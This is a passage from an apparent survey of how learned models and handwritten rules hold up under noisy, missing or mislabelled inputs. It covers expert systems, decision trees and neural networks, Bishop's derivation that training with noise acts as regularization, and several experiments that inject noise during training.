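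According to Shavlik and colleagues, *An Empirical Comparison of ID3 and Back-Propagation* (Fisher and McKusick, 1989) reported a stronger result for networks, which consistently beat ID3 under noise. *An Experimental Comparison of Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Algorithms* (Mooney et al., 1989), a shorter paper from the same group as the 1991 study, reported only "some indication" of an advantage. Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers coded the inputs. The 1991 study turned every feature into a set of yes-or-no inputs, which slightly improved ID3, and Shavlik and colleagues believed that other comparisons had not done this.

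When input values are missing, the comparison depends on how the gaps are filled as well as on the systems. Shavlik and colleagues deleted input values at random. When a tree needed a deleted value, they sent the case down every branch and weighted the results by how common each branch was. For the networks, they coded an unknown feature with $N$ possible values by setting all $N$ inputs to $1/N$, which worked better than setting them to 0 or 0.5. With this coding, the networks did well on all five datasets, while the trees fell far behind on the soybean data. The weighted method took too long to run on the letter-to-sound data, so the researchers filled the gaps with common values instead, which may have worsened the tree's results there.

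Even before the researchers deleted anything, the hearing data had values for only about 11 of the 58 features on average, because the expert who recorded the cases had left out whatever seemed irrelevant. For these gaps, setting all the inputs to 0 worked better than setting them to $1/N$. An expert's deliberate omission carries information, so it needs a different encoding from a value that was lost.

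The researchers also removed whole features from both the training and the test data. The accuracy of trees and networks then fell at about the same rate. Losing half of the features did little harm, and removing a few sometimes improved accuracy. A system trained without a feature can learn to use the others, which is much easier than working without a feature it relies on that goes missing after training.

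Shavlik and colleagues attribute the networks' small advantage to how each system uses evidence. A tree tests one feature at a time, and the result determines which feature it tests next. One wrong value near the top can send a case into the wrong part of the tree, where the remaining correct values may not help. A network adds up weighted evidence from all the features at once, so the correct values can outweigh the wrong one. The all-five rule and the three-of-five vote in the fever example differ in the same way.

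However, weighted sums alone are not enough for robustness. The study also included the perceptron, a network without a hidden layer that computes one weighted sum for each class. On clean data, it was nearly as accurate as the other systems on three of the five datasets. It fell behind more often on imperfect data, partly because missing values left classes that no weighted sum could separate perfectly. Training stopped when the procedure detected this, even if it had not found good weights.

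*Machine learning models for prediction of droplet collision outcomes* (Agarwal, 2021) trained classifiers on 7,898 published experiments to predict whether two droplets would merge, bounce or separate in one of two ways, then added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the measurements. A single decision tree was the least robust and lost much of its accuracy by a noise level of 5%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, lost less accuracy even though its trees use the same kind of thresholds. Thresholds alone therefore don't explain the single tree's weakness, which comes at least partly from relying on one path. The neural network was the least accurate on clean data but lost the least accuracy as noise increased, and it beat the forest at high noise levels.

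Agarwal does not state whether the noise was in the training data, the test data or both, so it is unclear whether the network learned to compensate for the noise or was less sensitive to it. Handwritten formulas from physics, which use only three measurements, predicted about 43% of the outcomes correctly, against more than 90% for the learned systems. Agarwal did not include the formulas in the noise test, so it is unknown how much accuracy they would lose.

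### A handwritten diagnostic system against a network

The trees and forests in these experiments were all learned from data. In *Learning from the experts*, Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues (2018) tested a system with hand-written rules. The system descends from Internist-1, a diagnostic program for general internal medicine from around 1980. Its knowledge base links diseases to findings, which include symptoms, signs a doctor observes, laboratory results and medical history. For each link, doctors rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the finding suggests the disease (its evoking strength) and how often patients with the disease have the finding (its frequency). They also rated how important it is to explain each finding (its import). Chest pain, for example, has a higher import than a headache.

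The program converts these ratings into points and ranks the diseases by total score. A finding adds between 1 and 80 points to a disease, depending on its evoking strength. The program subtracts points for each finding that the disease usually causes but the patient lacks, and for each finding the patient has that the disease doesn't explain. It also adds bonus points for some past illnesses. The score is a handwritten weighted sum, so it doesn't depend on a single path as a decision tree does.

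Ravuri and colleagues generated simulated patients from the knowledge base to train a network for the same task. Their simulator picked a disease, then the patient's age, sex and risk factors. It then went through the other findings from the most to the least frequent, choosing at random whether each was present. It ruled out impossible combinations and favoured findings that tend to occur together, such as fever and chills. It produced 400,000 cases for 250 common diseases and a million for all 630. The researchers set aside about a tenth of the cases for testing.

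The researchers compared the expert system with the network, with logistic regression (a single layer of weighted sums) and with a probability calculation that needed no training. The calculation used the doctors' frequency ratings and assumed that findings are independent once the disease is known. The researchers trained each learned model twice, once with laboratory results and once without. The table shows the share of test cases in which the correct disease ranked first and, in brackets, the share in which it ranked in the top three.

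| System | 250 diseases, with lab results | 250 diseases, no lab results | 630 diseases, with lab results | 630 diseases, no lab results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | 0.90 (0.98) | 0.71 (0.88) | 0.93 (0.96) | 0.59 (0.81) |
| Probability calculation | 0.94 (0.98) | 0.82 (0.94) | 0.93 (0.97) | 0.75 (0.88) |
| Logistic regression, trained with lab results | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.40 (0.56) | 0.81 (0.93) | 0.25 (0.38) |
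| Logistic regression, trained without | 0.65 (0.83) | 0.73 (0.89) | 0.35 (0.55) | 0.44 (0.63) |
| Network, trained with lab results | 0.99 (0.998) | 0.58 (0.71) | 0.98 (0.998) | 0.53 (0.66) |
| Network, trained without | 0.46 (0.60) | 0.92 (0.98) | 0.43 (0.56) | 0.88 (0.96) |

The network is clearly more accurate than the expert system when the training and test cases match. On 250 diseases without laboratory results, it ranks the right disease first in 92% of cases, against 71% for the expert system. But when a network trained with laboratory results is tested without them, its accuracy falls from 99% to 58%, while the expert system's falls from 90% to 71%. With 630 diseases, the expert system is still more accurate in this second test, but the gap is smaller and the expert system also loses a third of its accuracy.

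The opposite mismatch harms the network even more. When the researchers gave laboratory results to the network that had trained without them, its accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.46. These laboratory results were correct and highly informative, and they raised the expert system's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.90. The network's accuracy probably fell because the network represents each word in a finding by a list of numbers that starts out random, and training adjusts the numbers only for words that occur in the training cases. Words found only in laboratory results would have kept their random values and acted as noise.

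A hospital that knew about this problem could run both networks and use a one-line rule to choose between them, depending on whether laboratory results had arrived. On these cases, that arrangement would outperform the expert system with or without the results. The hospital could also train a single network with the laboratory results removed from some of the cases, but Ravuri and colleagues do not report a network trained this way. Both remedies work only for gaps that someone has foreseen. The expert system needed no preparation for missing laboratory results, although its score still fell by 19 percentage points without them.

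Part of that loss occurs because the expert system, like MYCIN, does not distinguish a missing result from a negative one. It subtracts points for any expected finding that is not on the patient's list, even if nobody has tested for it.

The researchers then withheld other kinds of findings. In this test, none of the systems received laboratory results, and the network had trained on history, signs and symptoms together.

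| Findings available | Expert system | Probability calculation | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, signs and symptoms | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| History and signs | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Signs and symptoms | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Signs only | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| History and symptoms | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| History only | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
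| Symptoms only | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The network stays well ahead as long as the signs, the most informative findings in this set, are available. Without them it loses 38 points and the expert system loses 23, which leaves the network only slightly ahead. With symptoms alone, the two rank the right disease first equally often, but the expert system has it in its top three in 56% of cases and the network in 47%. The probability calculation beats both whenever the signs are missing. A calculation from explicit probabilities can thus handle a large gap in the findings better than a handwritten score or a network that was not trained on such gaps.

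### The noise test, and whether the simulator favours the network

To test the effect of noise, Ravuri and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 50% of the cases, either by adding one to five common findings to a case or by removing one to five findings at random. The expert system and the probability calculation were resilient to both changes. The network lost accuracy as the noise increased, but it stayed more accurate than either of the other two.

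Which system was more robust therefore depends on the measure. If robustness means a small fall in accuracy, the handwritten system seems to have done better than the ordinary network, contrary to the common claim. But the network started 21 points ahead, so it still made fewer wrong diagnoses at every noise level tested.

The researchers trained another network on cases to which they had added two common findings at random. This network had the robustness that the ordinary one lacked. The lowest accuracy they mention for it is 86%, with five added findings, compared with 92% without noise. If half of the cases in that setting were corrupted (the top of the range) and accuracy on the other half stayed at 92%, accuracy on the corrupted half was about 80%. One of the two kinds of noise in the test was also used in training, so the result does not show how the network would handle errors of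 a different kind.

This noise was also mild for the expert system. Common findings usually have a low evoking strength and a low import, so adding one hardly changes any score. When the researchers added findings completely at random, the accuracy of every system dropped sharply. They did not publish those figures, because a random finding can change the correct diagnosis. For example, a patient with a sore throat and a runny nose probably has a cold, but a severe throat infection becomes more likely if the patient also cannot breathe.

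All these cases came from the simulator, which gives the network two advantages. First, the network trained on hundreds of thousands of cases from the same simulator, while the doctors who wrote the expert system's ratings had real patients in mind. Second, the simulator generates findings according to their frequency, while the expert system's scores also depend on evoking strength and import. These two ratings may be useful with real patients, but the simulator doesn't use them.

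The probability calculation gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It uses only the frequency ratings and learns from no cases, yet on 250 diseases without laboratory results it scores 0.82, about halfway between the expert system's 0.71 and the network's 0.92. So a method that simply matches how the simulator works can achieve about half of the network's lead. The rest probably comes from patterns that the calculation ignores, such as findings that occur together. Real patients show such patterns too, but not necessarily the simulator's.

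The network's only test on real patients does not settle the question, because Ravuri and colleagues did not run the expert system on the same patients. They added intensive-care records for seven diseases to the training data, and the new network put the right disease first for 63% of the test patients from those records. They suspected that errors in automatically extracting findings and diagnoses from the notes had lowered this figure. It was 99% when they included only two of the diseases, but one of these was premature birth, which should be easy to tell apart from the adult diseases in the knowledge base.

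The test favoured the network because the findings came from the same source as its training data, so its lead of 0.92 to 0.71 could shrink or vanish with real patients. Even with this advantage, the network's score fell to 0.58 without laboratory results, and there is little reason to expect a smaller fall in a hospital.

### Random error and missing values in engine data

A recent warning system for aircraft engines shows a similar contrast between noise and missing values. The system, described in *Dynamic rough set learning for reliable early warning in industrial time-series systems* (Zakaria, 2026), classifies stretches of sensor data as healthy, warning or critical, according to how many flight cycles the engine has left. It compares each new stretch with labelled examples from the training data. If all the examples within a certain distance have the same label, the classification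 counts as certain. If their labels differ, the case lies in a boundary region, and the system can raise a warning or refer the case to an engineer. The system is learned, but anyone can inspect the examples behind each decision.

Zakaria tested the system on simulated engine data from NASA, using 532 stretches from 15 engines not in the training data. The table gives the overall accuracy and the F1 score for the warning class, which combines the share of true warnings that the system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The noise level is the standard deviation of the error added to the inputs, which the system had scaled so that their values in the training data ran from 0 to 1.

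| Corruption | Accuracy | F1 score for the warning class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.865 | 0.56 |
| Noise of 0.03 | 0.867 | 0.58 |
| Noise of 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.58 |
| 10% of values missing | 0.842 | 0.50 |
| 30% of values missing | 0.780 | 0.29 |

Noise barely changes the results, but missing values halve the score for the class that matters most in an early-warning system. This is probably because of how the system measures distance and fills gaps. It adds up the differences over 118 inputs, so independent errors largely cancel out. It replaces a missing value with the median from the training data, which is usually a healthy value because about two thirds of the stretches come from healthy engines. Each gap therefore makes a worn engine look healthier, and because these errors all go in the same direction, they don't cancel out. The same thing happened in the fever example, where a normal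 temperature of 36.8 °C filled the gap.

On clean data, four standard methods scored higher than this system on a measure that weights all three classes equally. The best, a random forest, scored 0.87, compared with 0.79 for this system. Zakaria did not test these methods on the corrupted inputs, and none of them was a neural network. The experiment therefore shows which kind of corruption harms one transparent system, but not how that system compares with others under noise.

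### Wrong answers in the training data

Two other comparisons corrupted only the training labels, so they don't directly test noisy inputs or handwritten rules. They are still relevant because researchers often cite such results as evidence that rules are robust or brittle.

*Fuzzy Rule Based Classification Systems versus Crisp Robust Learners* (Sáez, Luengo and Herrera, 2011) compared ordinary decision trees with fuzzy rules, both learned from data. The trees came from C4.5, a successor to ID3 that prunes its trees to reduce the effect of noise. With fuzzy rules, a reading just outside a rule's range still counts partly, much like a reading near the threshold in Duch's averaged rules. The fuzzy method also gives each rule a weight and adds up the support from all the rules that apply.

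Across 19 datasets, the fuzzy rules averaged 85.8% accuracy with clean labels and the trees 83.9%. With 20% of the training labels changed at random, the averages fell to 83.7% and 80.3%. The fuzzy rules lost about 2.5% of their accuracy and the trees 4.7%. In a second test, only examples from the most common class were mislabeled, always as the second most common class. The trees then lost slightly less than the fuzzy rules at noise levels of 5% and 20%, and slightly more at 10% and 15%.

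With 20% random label noise, the number of branches that serve as rules in the trees grew by 30%, which suggests that the trees were adding rules to fit the wrong labels, while the number of fuzzy rules fell by 8%. Sáez and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the sloping edges and the weights. But the two methods also search for rules in different ways, and the study did not include a version of the fuzzy method with sharp edges, so it cannot show how much the slopes contribute.

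In the other comparison, *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) studied systems that decide whether a user may open a file or carry out some other operation. The researchers gave the same partly mislabelled requests to a program that extracts rules and to boosted trees, a learned model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Because some requests matched no rule or matched rules that disagreed, they compared the two systems only on requests that the rules could decide. They counted wrongful refusals and wrongful permissions separately.

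This separation was necessary because most methods of choosing the rules gave one-sided results. One method produced only rules that refuse requests, so it never permitted a forbidden request but also refused every legitimate one.

When 15% of the training labels for a document-sharing policy were wrong, a method that balanced the two kinds of rule had lower error rates than the boosted trees. Its rules refused 1.1% of legitimate requests, against 4.4% for the trees, and permitted 12.5% of forbidden ones, against 24.0%. However, the rules decided only about 15% of all requests.

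Only 5.5% of requests under this policy are legitimate, so if a 15% error rate affects both kinds of request equally, about three quarters of the training examples marked "permit" are really forbidden requests. A rule that covers many similar requests can match the correct majority of their labels despite the errors, whereas a flexible model can fit the errors one by one.

The rules outperformed the boosted trees on both measures when between 2% and 15% of the labels were wrong. With perfect labels, the boosted trees' rate of wrongly permitted requests was 0.4 percentage points lower than the rules' rate. With 25% of the labels wrong, the rules also performed worse, and their advantage on refusals was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

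The result also depended on how the researchers set up the boosted trees, which permit a request when their estimated probability passes a cut-off. The cut-off was 0.5 in the main comparison. When Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tuned it on separate data, the boosted trees wrongly permitted fewer requests than the rules did, by about three percentage points. The rules did better on both measures in only one of the four set-ups, and in none of them on a second policy, for managing a workforce. On that second policy, with the balanced method, the rules wrongly permitted 15 percentage points fewer of the forbidden requests than the boosted trees but wrongly refused 35 points more of the legitimate ones, so the choice between them depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes.

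## Adding noise during training: theory and experiments

A network trained on the ward's noisy readings puts its fever alarm at about 38.16 °C instead of 38.0. Developers who have only clean records can get the same effect with noise injection, adding random errors to the inputs during training while leaving the correct answers unchanged. Training passes through the records many times with new random errors each time, so no input repeats exactly and the network cannot easily fit individual records too closely.

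### A penalty on steepness

In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) worked out how adding noise during training affects the trained function. Tikhonov regularization is a standard way to keep a fitted function smooth by adding a penalty for steepness or curvature to the error that training minimises.

Take a network with one input $x$, an output $y(x)$ and a correct answer $t$. Ordinary training minimises the average squared error

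$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\langle (y(x) - t)^2 \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over all cases. With noise injection, the network receives $x + \xi$ instead of $x$, where $\xi$ is a random error with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$. If the error is small, the output is approximately

$$y(x + \xi) \approx y(x) + \xi\, y'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^2 y''(x)$$

Subtracting $t$, squaring, and keeping terms up to $\xi^2$ gives

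$$(y - t)^2 + 2\xi\,(y - t)\,y' + \xi^2\left[(y')^2 + (y - t)\,y''\right]$$

Now average over the noise. The middle term disappears because $\xi$ has mean zero, and $\xi^2$ becomes $\eta^2$. The error under noise is therefore

$$\tilde{E} \approx E + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left\langle (y')^2 + (y - t)\,y'' \right\rangle$$

(The paper prints the last term with an extra factor of ½, which makes no difference because the term drops out in the next step.)

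The squared slope is a penalty on steepness. The term with the second derivative is awkward, because it can be negative without limit, and Bishop's main result is that training can ignore it. Without noise, the function with the lowest squared error returns the average of the correct answers for each input. With noise, the best function differs from that average only by an amount of order $\eta^2$. So at any given $x$, the average of $y - t$ is also of order $\eta^2$, and multiplying by the $\eta^2$ in front makes the whole term of order $\eta^4$. Individual answers can still lie far from the output, as long as their average is close to it. For a network with many inputs, this leaves

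$$\tilde{E} \approx E + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left\langle \lVert \nabla y \rVert^2 \right\rangle$$

By the earlier formula for steep and shallow networks, the penalty is half the average variance that the input noise causes in the output.

The derivation assumes that the noise is small, has mean zero and the same variance for every input, and is independent both across inputs and of the correct answer. It also assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to approximate the average answer everywhere. A stuck sensor, a constant bias, or electrical interference that hits several sensors at once breaks these assumptions.

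Networks that give yes-or-no answers are usually trained with a different error measure, cross-entropy, which is large for confident wrong answers. For this measure, Bishop finds the same penalty divided by $y(1 - y)$. A single S-shaped unit with weight $w$ has slope $w\,y(1 - y)$, so its penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 w^2\, y(1 - y)$. This is largest where the output is 0.5 and almost zero where the output is close to 0 or 1, so small noise mainly changes the function near the decision boundary. The noise in the fever alarm is too large for this approximation. The alarm's weight is 10, so a typical thermometer error of 0.2 °C moves the weighted sum by 2, enough to raise $p$ from 0.50 to 0.88, and the slope and curvature at one point do not describe such a steep curve well.

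According to Bishop, a developer can also get the same result for small noise by adding the penalty directly to the training error, or by training on clean data and then correcting the weights with a formula. He also notes that the analysis applies to any smooth function with adjustable settings, not just neural networks.

### A straight line, with numbers

Suppose the correct output is simply the input, $y = x$, and the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The sensor adds noise with a variance of 0.25. A model with one setting, the slope $a$, returns $a$ times the reading. Its mean squared error on noisy inputs is

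$$(1 - a)^2 + 0.25\,a^2$$

The first part is the error on clean inputs, and the second is the penalty on the slope. (The factor of ½ is left out here.) A straight line has no curvature, so Bishop's formula is exact for it at any noise level.

Training on clean data gives a slope of 1, with an error of 0 on clean inputs and 0.25 on noisy ones. Training on noisy data gives a slope of 0.8, which lowers the error on noisy inputs to 0.20 but raises the error on clean inputs to 0.04. The smaller slope helps on noisy inputs because a reading of 2 is more likely to come from a true value below 2 with positive noise than from a true value above 2 with negative noise. For that reading, the best guess of the true value is 1.6.

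For noise of variance $v$, the best slope is $1/(1 + v)$. The table shows what happens when the noise during use differs from the noise during training.

| Noise variance in training | Slope | Error with no noise | Error at variance 0.25 | Error at variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| A mix of 0, 0.25 and 1 in equal parts | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

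The slope of 0.8 performs better than the slope of 1 only if the real noise has a variance above 0.11. If an engineer injects noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 but the sensor's real noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 (a variance of 0.09), the injection makes the model worse. Mixed training is not the best at any noise level, but it comes close at 0.25 and avoids the largest errors at the other two levels.

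A constant bias needs a different correction than random noise does. If every reading is 0.5 too high, a model trained on such readings learns to subtract 0.5 and has no error. On the same readings, a model trained with random noise of the same average size has an error of 0.20, only slightly better than the clean-trained model's 0.25.

### When little of the input survives

Bishop's formula describes the effect of small noise. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) studied very heavy noise. They trained small networks on three sets of tiny greyscale images: handwritten digits (MNIST), Japanese characters and items of clothing. During training, each pixel had a probability $p$ of being replaced by a random shade of grey. The labels stayed correct, and the test images were clean.

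People can barely recognise the training images when three quarters of the pixels have been replaced. The networks still correctly classified 80–90% of the clean digits and 70–80% of the characters and clothing, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

To explain this, Tahmassebpur and colleagues analysed very wide networks, whose training is mathematically equivalent to comparing a new image with every training image. Consider the overlap between two images, which is the average product of their pixel values after centring. If a share $\epsilon = 1 - p$ of a training image survives, its average overlap with a test image shrinks to $\epsilon$ times the clean value, and random variation swamps it. Over $n$ training images of the same class, however, the surviving signal grows in proportion to $n$ and the random variation only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. In the sum, what remains of the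 class is its average image. The network picks the class $i$ with the highest score

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k\left(\bar{x}^{\,i}_k - \bar{x}_k\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels, $x_k$ is a pixel of the test image, $\bar{x}^{\,i}_k$ is the average of that pixel over the clean images of class $i$, and $\bar{x}_k$ is its average over all images. This is a centroid classifier, which assigns each case to the class whose average it most resembles. The result holds for any number of layers and any distribution of the noise, provided that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and there are many pixels. In experiments with finite networks, it matched the outputs well once about 90% of the pixels were random.

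The theory also predicts that the ratio of signal to random variation grows in proportion to $\epsilon^2 d n$. If the surviving share falls from 10% to 3%, a developer needs about eleven times as many examples to compensate.

So the network tolerates heavy noise because it only compares inputs with class averages. This works for digits, because the average 3 still looks like a 3, but it fails when a class has members on both sides of another class. If "abnormal" includes temperatures that are too low and ones that are too high, its average may be a normal temperature, and a centroid classifier cannot separate the two classes.

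Tahmassebpur and colleagues also varied the noise in the test images of digits. As with the straight line, accuracy was best when the training noise was about as strong as the test noise. On clean images, the networks trained without noise were the most accurate.

### Rare cases that a noise-trained system gives up

One of the earliest experiments with noise injection shows where accuracy on clean inputs can be lost. In *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, Gallant (1987) used a network instead of an expert system's rules to diagnose faults in an imaginary lemonade factory. The factory's fuel cell turns hydrogen and oxygen into water and electricity, and the electricity runs a lemon squeezer and a refrigerator. The operator has eight yes-or-no readings, such as "the temperature is too high", and each is wrong between 5% and 25%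 of the time. The factory is either working normally or has one of eight failures.

For each state, Gallant wrote down the readings that perfect gauges would give, how often the state occurs and how important it is to detect. This gave 78 training examples: 40 copies of normal operation, 20 of a hydrogen problem (rare but given a high weight) and 18 in total for the other seven failures. At each of 10,000 training steps, the program picked an example and flipped each reading with that gauge's error probability. Another network trained on the same examples without the flips.

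| Training | Score on noisy cases, out of 1,000 | Noise-free examples diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| With noise | about 810 | 90% |
| Without noise | about 750 | 100% |

Always answering "normal" would score 513. Training with noise clearly improves results on noisy cases, but the noise-trained network gets some clean examples wrong. Gallant's numbers are enough to infer which ones these probably were.

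If only the temperature gauge signals a problem, a factory with perfect gauges must have a broken refrigerator, but in the noisy factory the reading could also be false, since the gauge is wrong 10% of the time. A broken refrigerator accounts for 4 of the 78 examples and has a 90% chance of producing this reading, which gives a weight of 3.6. Normal operation accounts for 40 examples and has a 10% chance, which gives 4.0. The other readings are equally likely in both cases, so the best answer on noisy cases is "normal", by a small margin. The same calculation for a blocked water line, which only the taste reading reveals, gives 1.9 against 2.0 for normal operation.

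Even a perfect classifier for the noisy factory would thus miss two real failures whose gauges are working correctly. Gallant also mentions that the noise-trained network diagnoses a hydrogen problem when both hydrogen gauges are normal but the other readings fit such a problem. But without noise, a broken fuel cell produces exactly this pattern. Together, the three failures account for 8 of the 78 examples, which would explain the 90%.

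Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious a missed failure is. Gallant counted a broken refrigerator as twice as important as normal operation. If the factor were three, the failure's weight would be 5.4 and the best classifier would report it. A developer who injects noise and looks only at overall accuracy in effect sets all such factors to one.

A similar loss can happen with continuous inputs. Suppose a machine vibrates dangerously between 2,990 and 3,010 revolutions per minute, and its controller should change the speed whenever it is in that range. If the speed sensor's error has a standard deviation of 20 revolutions per minute and all nearby speeds are equally common, even a reading of 3,000 leaves only a 38% chance that the machine is in the range. A network trained on such readings to be right as often as possible never reacts, and installing a better sensor later would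 not change that. In general, training with noise makes a network ignore any range narrower than about 1.35 standard deviations of the noise. If the sensor error were 10 revolutions per minute instead, the network would learn to react between about 2,991 and 3,009, which is almost the full range.

Some information remains in the first case, since a well-trained network still outputs 0.38 at 3,000 and much lower values elsewhere. If a missed vibration is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary change of speed, the controller should act whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 11, and it would then react to every reading near the dangerous range. Developers can protect a small region by choosing a cut-off that reflects the harm from each kind of error, but they first have to know that the region exists, and a test set with few cases from it will barely show the loss.

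Gallant argued that a conventional expert system for the factory would be hard to write without making it brittle, because a rule such as "if one or both hydrogen readings indicate a problem, conclude a hydrogen problem" ignores the other gauges. He did not build such a system for comparison. His training data came entirely from tables that a person had written, and the gauge errors were independent, so a programmer could have applied Bayes' theorem to the same tables, adding up log-likelihood ratios as in the infection test, to get the best possible classifier without any training. The experiment provides good evidence that noise injection improves a network, but little evidence of how well carefully written rules would do.

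### Noise that differs from the real fault

Developers in a real factory don't have the correct error rates. Shekar, Rebelo de Sá and colleagues (2018), in *Building robust prediction models for defective sensor data using Artificial Neural Networks*, used vehicle data supplied by the engineering company Bosch. The task was to classify a fuel system's health into seven grades from 149 measured and calculated signals. Earlier models, including decision trees and random forests, had all relied on roughly the same few signals and became unreliable when a sensor for one of those signals failed.

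The researchers trained some networks with 20 to 140 inputs set to zero, to imitate dead sensors, and others with the same numbers of inputs replaced by random values, to imitate noisy sensors. They chose a new random set of inputs for each record, because a network would learn to ignore sensors that were always bad.

The network trained on intact data lost accuracy steeply as more inputs were set to zero ("dead" inputs). With 140 dead inputs, it was about 50% accurate, little better than the 47% achieved by always naming the most common grade. A network trained with 80 dead inputs was still about 85% accurate with 100 dead inputs. When the researchers gave the networks trained on dead inputs random values instead of zeros, accuracy fell much sooner, although training with dead inputs still helped somewhat.

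Training with random inputs carried over to dead inputs better than the reverse. A network trained with 80 random inputs reached 88% with 40 random inputs and also did well with dead ones. Shekar and colleagues attribute this to the random values including numbers close to zero. A network that has learned to discount implausible values can also discount a zero, but training only with zeros doesn't teach a network to handle misleading values.

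However, the dead inputs may have been milder than real dead sensors. The researchers scaled every signal to a mean of zero and apparently inserted the zeros afterwards, so each zero would represent the signal's average. If a coolant temperature averages 90 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, a sensor stuck at 0 °C produces a scaled value of −18. The training would not have prepared the network for such a value. An engineer could avoid this problem by adding a check that detects the fault and replaces the value with the average.

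The strength of the noise matters as well as its kind. In *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise which of four tactics a swarm of ten attacking drones was using. The inputs were the drones' simulated positions and velocities over 50 time steps. The researchers trained a separate network at each of 51 levels of added Gaussian noise, from none to 50, and tested each network at the other levels too.

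Networks trained on stronger noise made more mistakes at low noise and fewer at high noise, the same pattern as in the table for the straight line. A network trained on all 51 noise levels together improved on these results at most levels, whereas mixed training was only a compromise for the straight line. One likely reason is that a network that receives 50 time steps can estimate how noisy a case is from the jitter of the tracks and adjust its decision, while a single slope must be the same for every case. Another is that the mixed training set was 51 times as large, although all of its cases were noisy copies of the same simulated engagements. The study did not separate these two effects.

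Training under varied conditions also helped when the conditions differed in something other than noise. Networks trained against one pattern of defending movements did poorly against dissimilar patterns, but a network trained on all five patterns was more than 90% accurate on four of them.

### Image networks

Research on images has produced conflicting results on whether training with one kind of corruption helps with another. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that networks trained on one type of distortion outperformed people on that type but did very badly on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not prepare a network for uniform noise, although people see the two as quite similar. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness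 to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, then provided a standard test with 15 types of corruption, including blur, fog and several kinds of noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reported that training with Gaussian noise of carefully tuned strength improved accuracy on many of the test's corruptions that the network had not seen in training.

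Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, studied the structure of noise injected into the outputs of a network's intermediate layer. Unstructured noise varies equally and independently in every unit of the layer. To make structured noise, they measured how the layer's outputs differed between paired clean and altered images, then generated random noise with the same pattern of variation. This noise mostly pushes the outputs in the same directions as the alteration does, for example motion blur. They then retrained the later layers on clean images with the noise in place, so that these layers would learn to ignore changes in those directions.

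The table gives accuracy on small images of clothing, averaged over ten runs. Both kinds of noise had the same total strength, and the structured noise came from the same alteration used in the test.

| Alteration in the test | No injected noise | Unstructured noise | Structured noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Impulse noise | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Motion blur | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
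| A black square over part of the image | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Changed brightness | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Unstructured noise helped with alterations that resemble noise, did almost nothing for blur or covered areas, and lowered accuracy on brightness changes by 13 percentage points. Structured noise helped with the alteration it was modelled on, except for elastic distortion, but gave little or no protection against most others. The exceptions were closely related pairs: Gaussian and impulse noise, and to a lesser extent brightness and snow.

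Preble and colleagues expect that Gaussian noise added to the input images would also do little against alterations such as blur, but they did not test this, and it seems to conflict with the result of Rusak and colleagues. A difference in set-up could explain the conflict. Preble and colleagues froze the early layers and retrained only the later ones, whereas a network trained from the input onwards can also change the features that its early layers detect. Developers cannot safely assume that training with noise will protect against a kind of corruption they have not tested.

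Stronger injected noise also lowered accuracy on clean images, for every alteration. For most everyday alterations, moderate noise worked best, while deliberate attacks that use knowledge of the network called for stronger noise. Structured noise modelled on one such attack protected against others about equally well, which suggests that the attacks push the network's outputs in similar directions. Training directly on attacked images worked better still, with 74% accuracy against 57% for structured noise in one comparison. (Developers can also add noise when the network makes its decisions and take a vote, a method called randomized smoothing, which gives the guarantees described under formal proofs.)

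### Agents that learn from their own noisy sensors

In all these experiments, the correct answers used for training were free of noise. An agent that learns by trial and error often has to judge its own success from its sensors, and sensor noise then corrupts that judgment as well as the inputs.

In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) trained simulated agents to reach any position they were given, using 64 distance readings from a laser scanner. The basic method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, treats every attempt as a successful example of reaching the place where the agent ended up, even if that was not its goal. A weighted version also gives a reward when the readings at the current position differ from those at the goal by less than 0.1. Their own method adds negative feedback for missing the original goal, and judges closeness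 with a network that has learned which positions tend to follow each other within a few steps.

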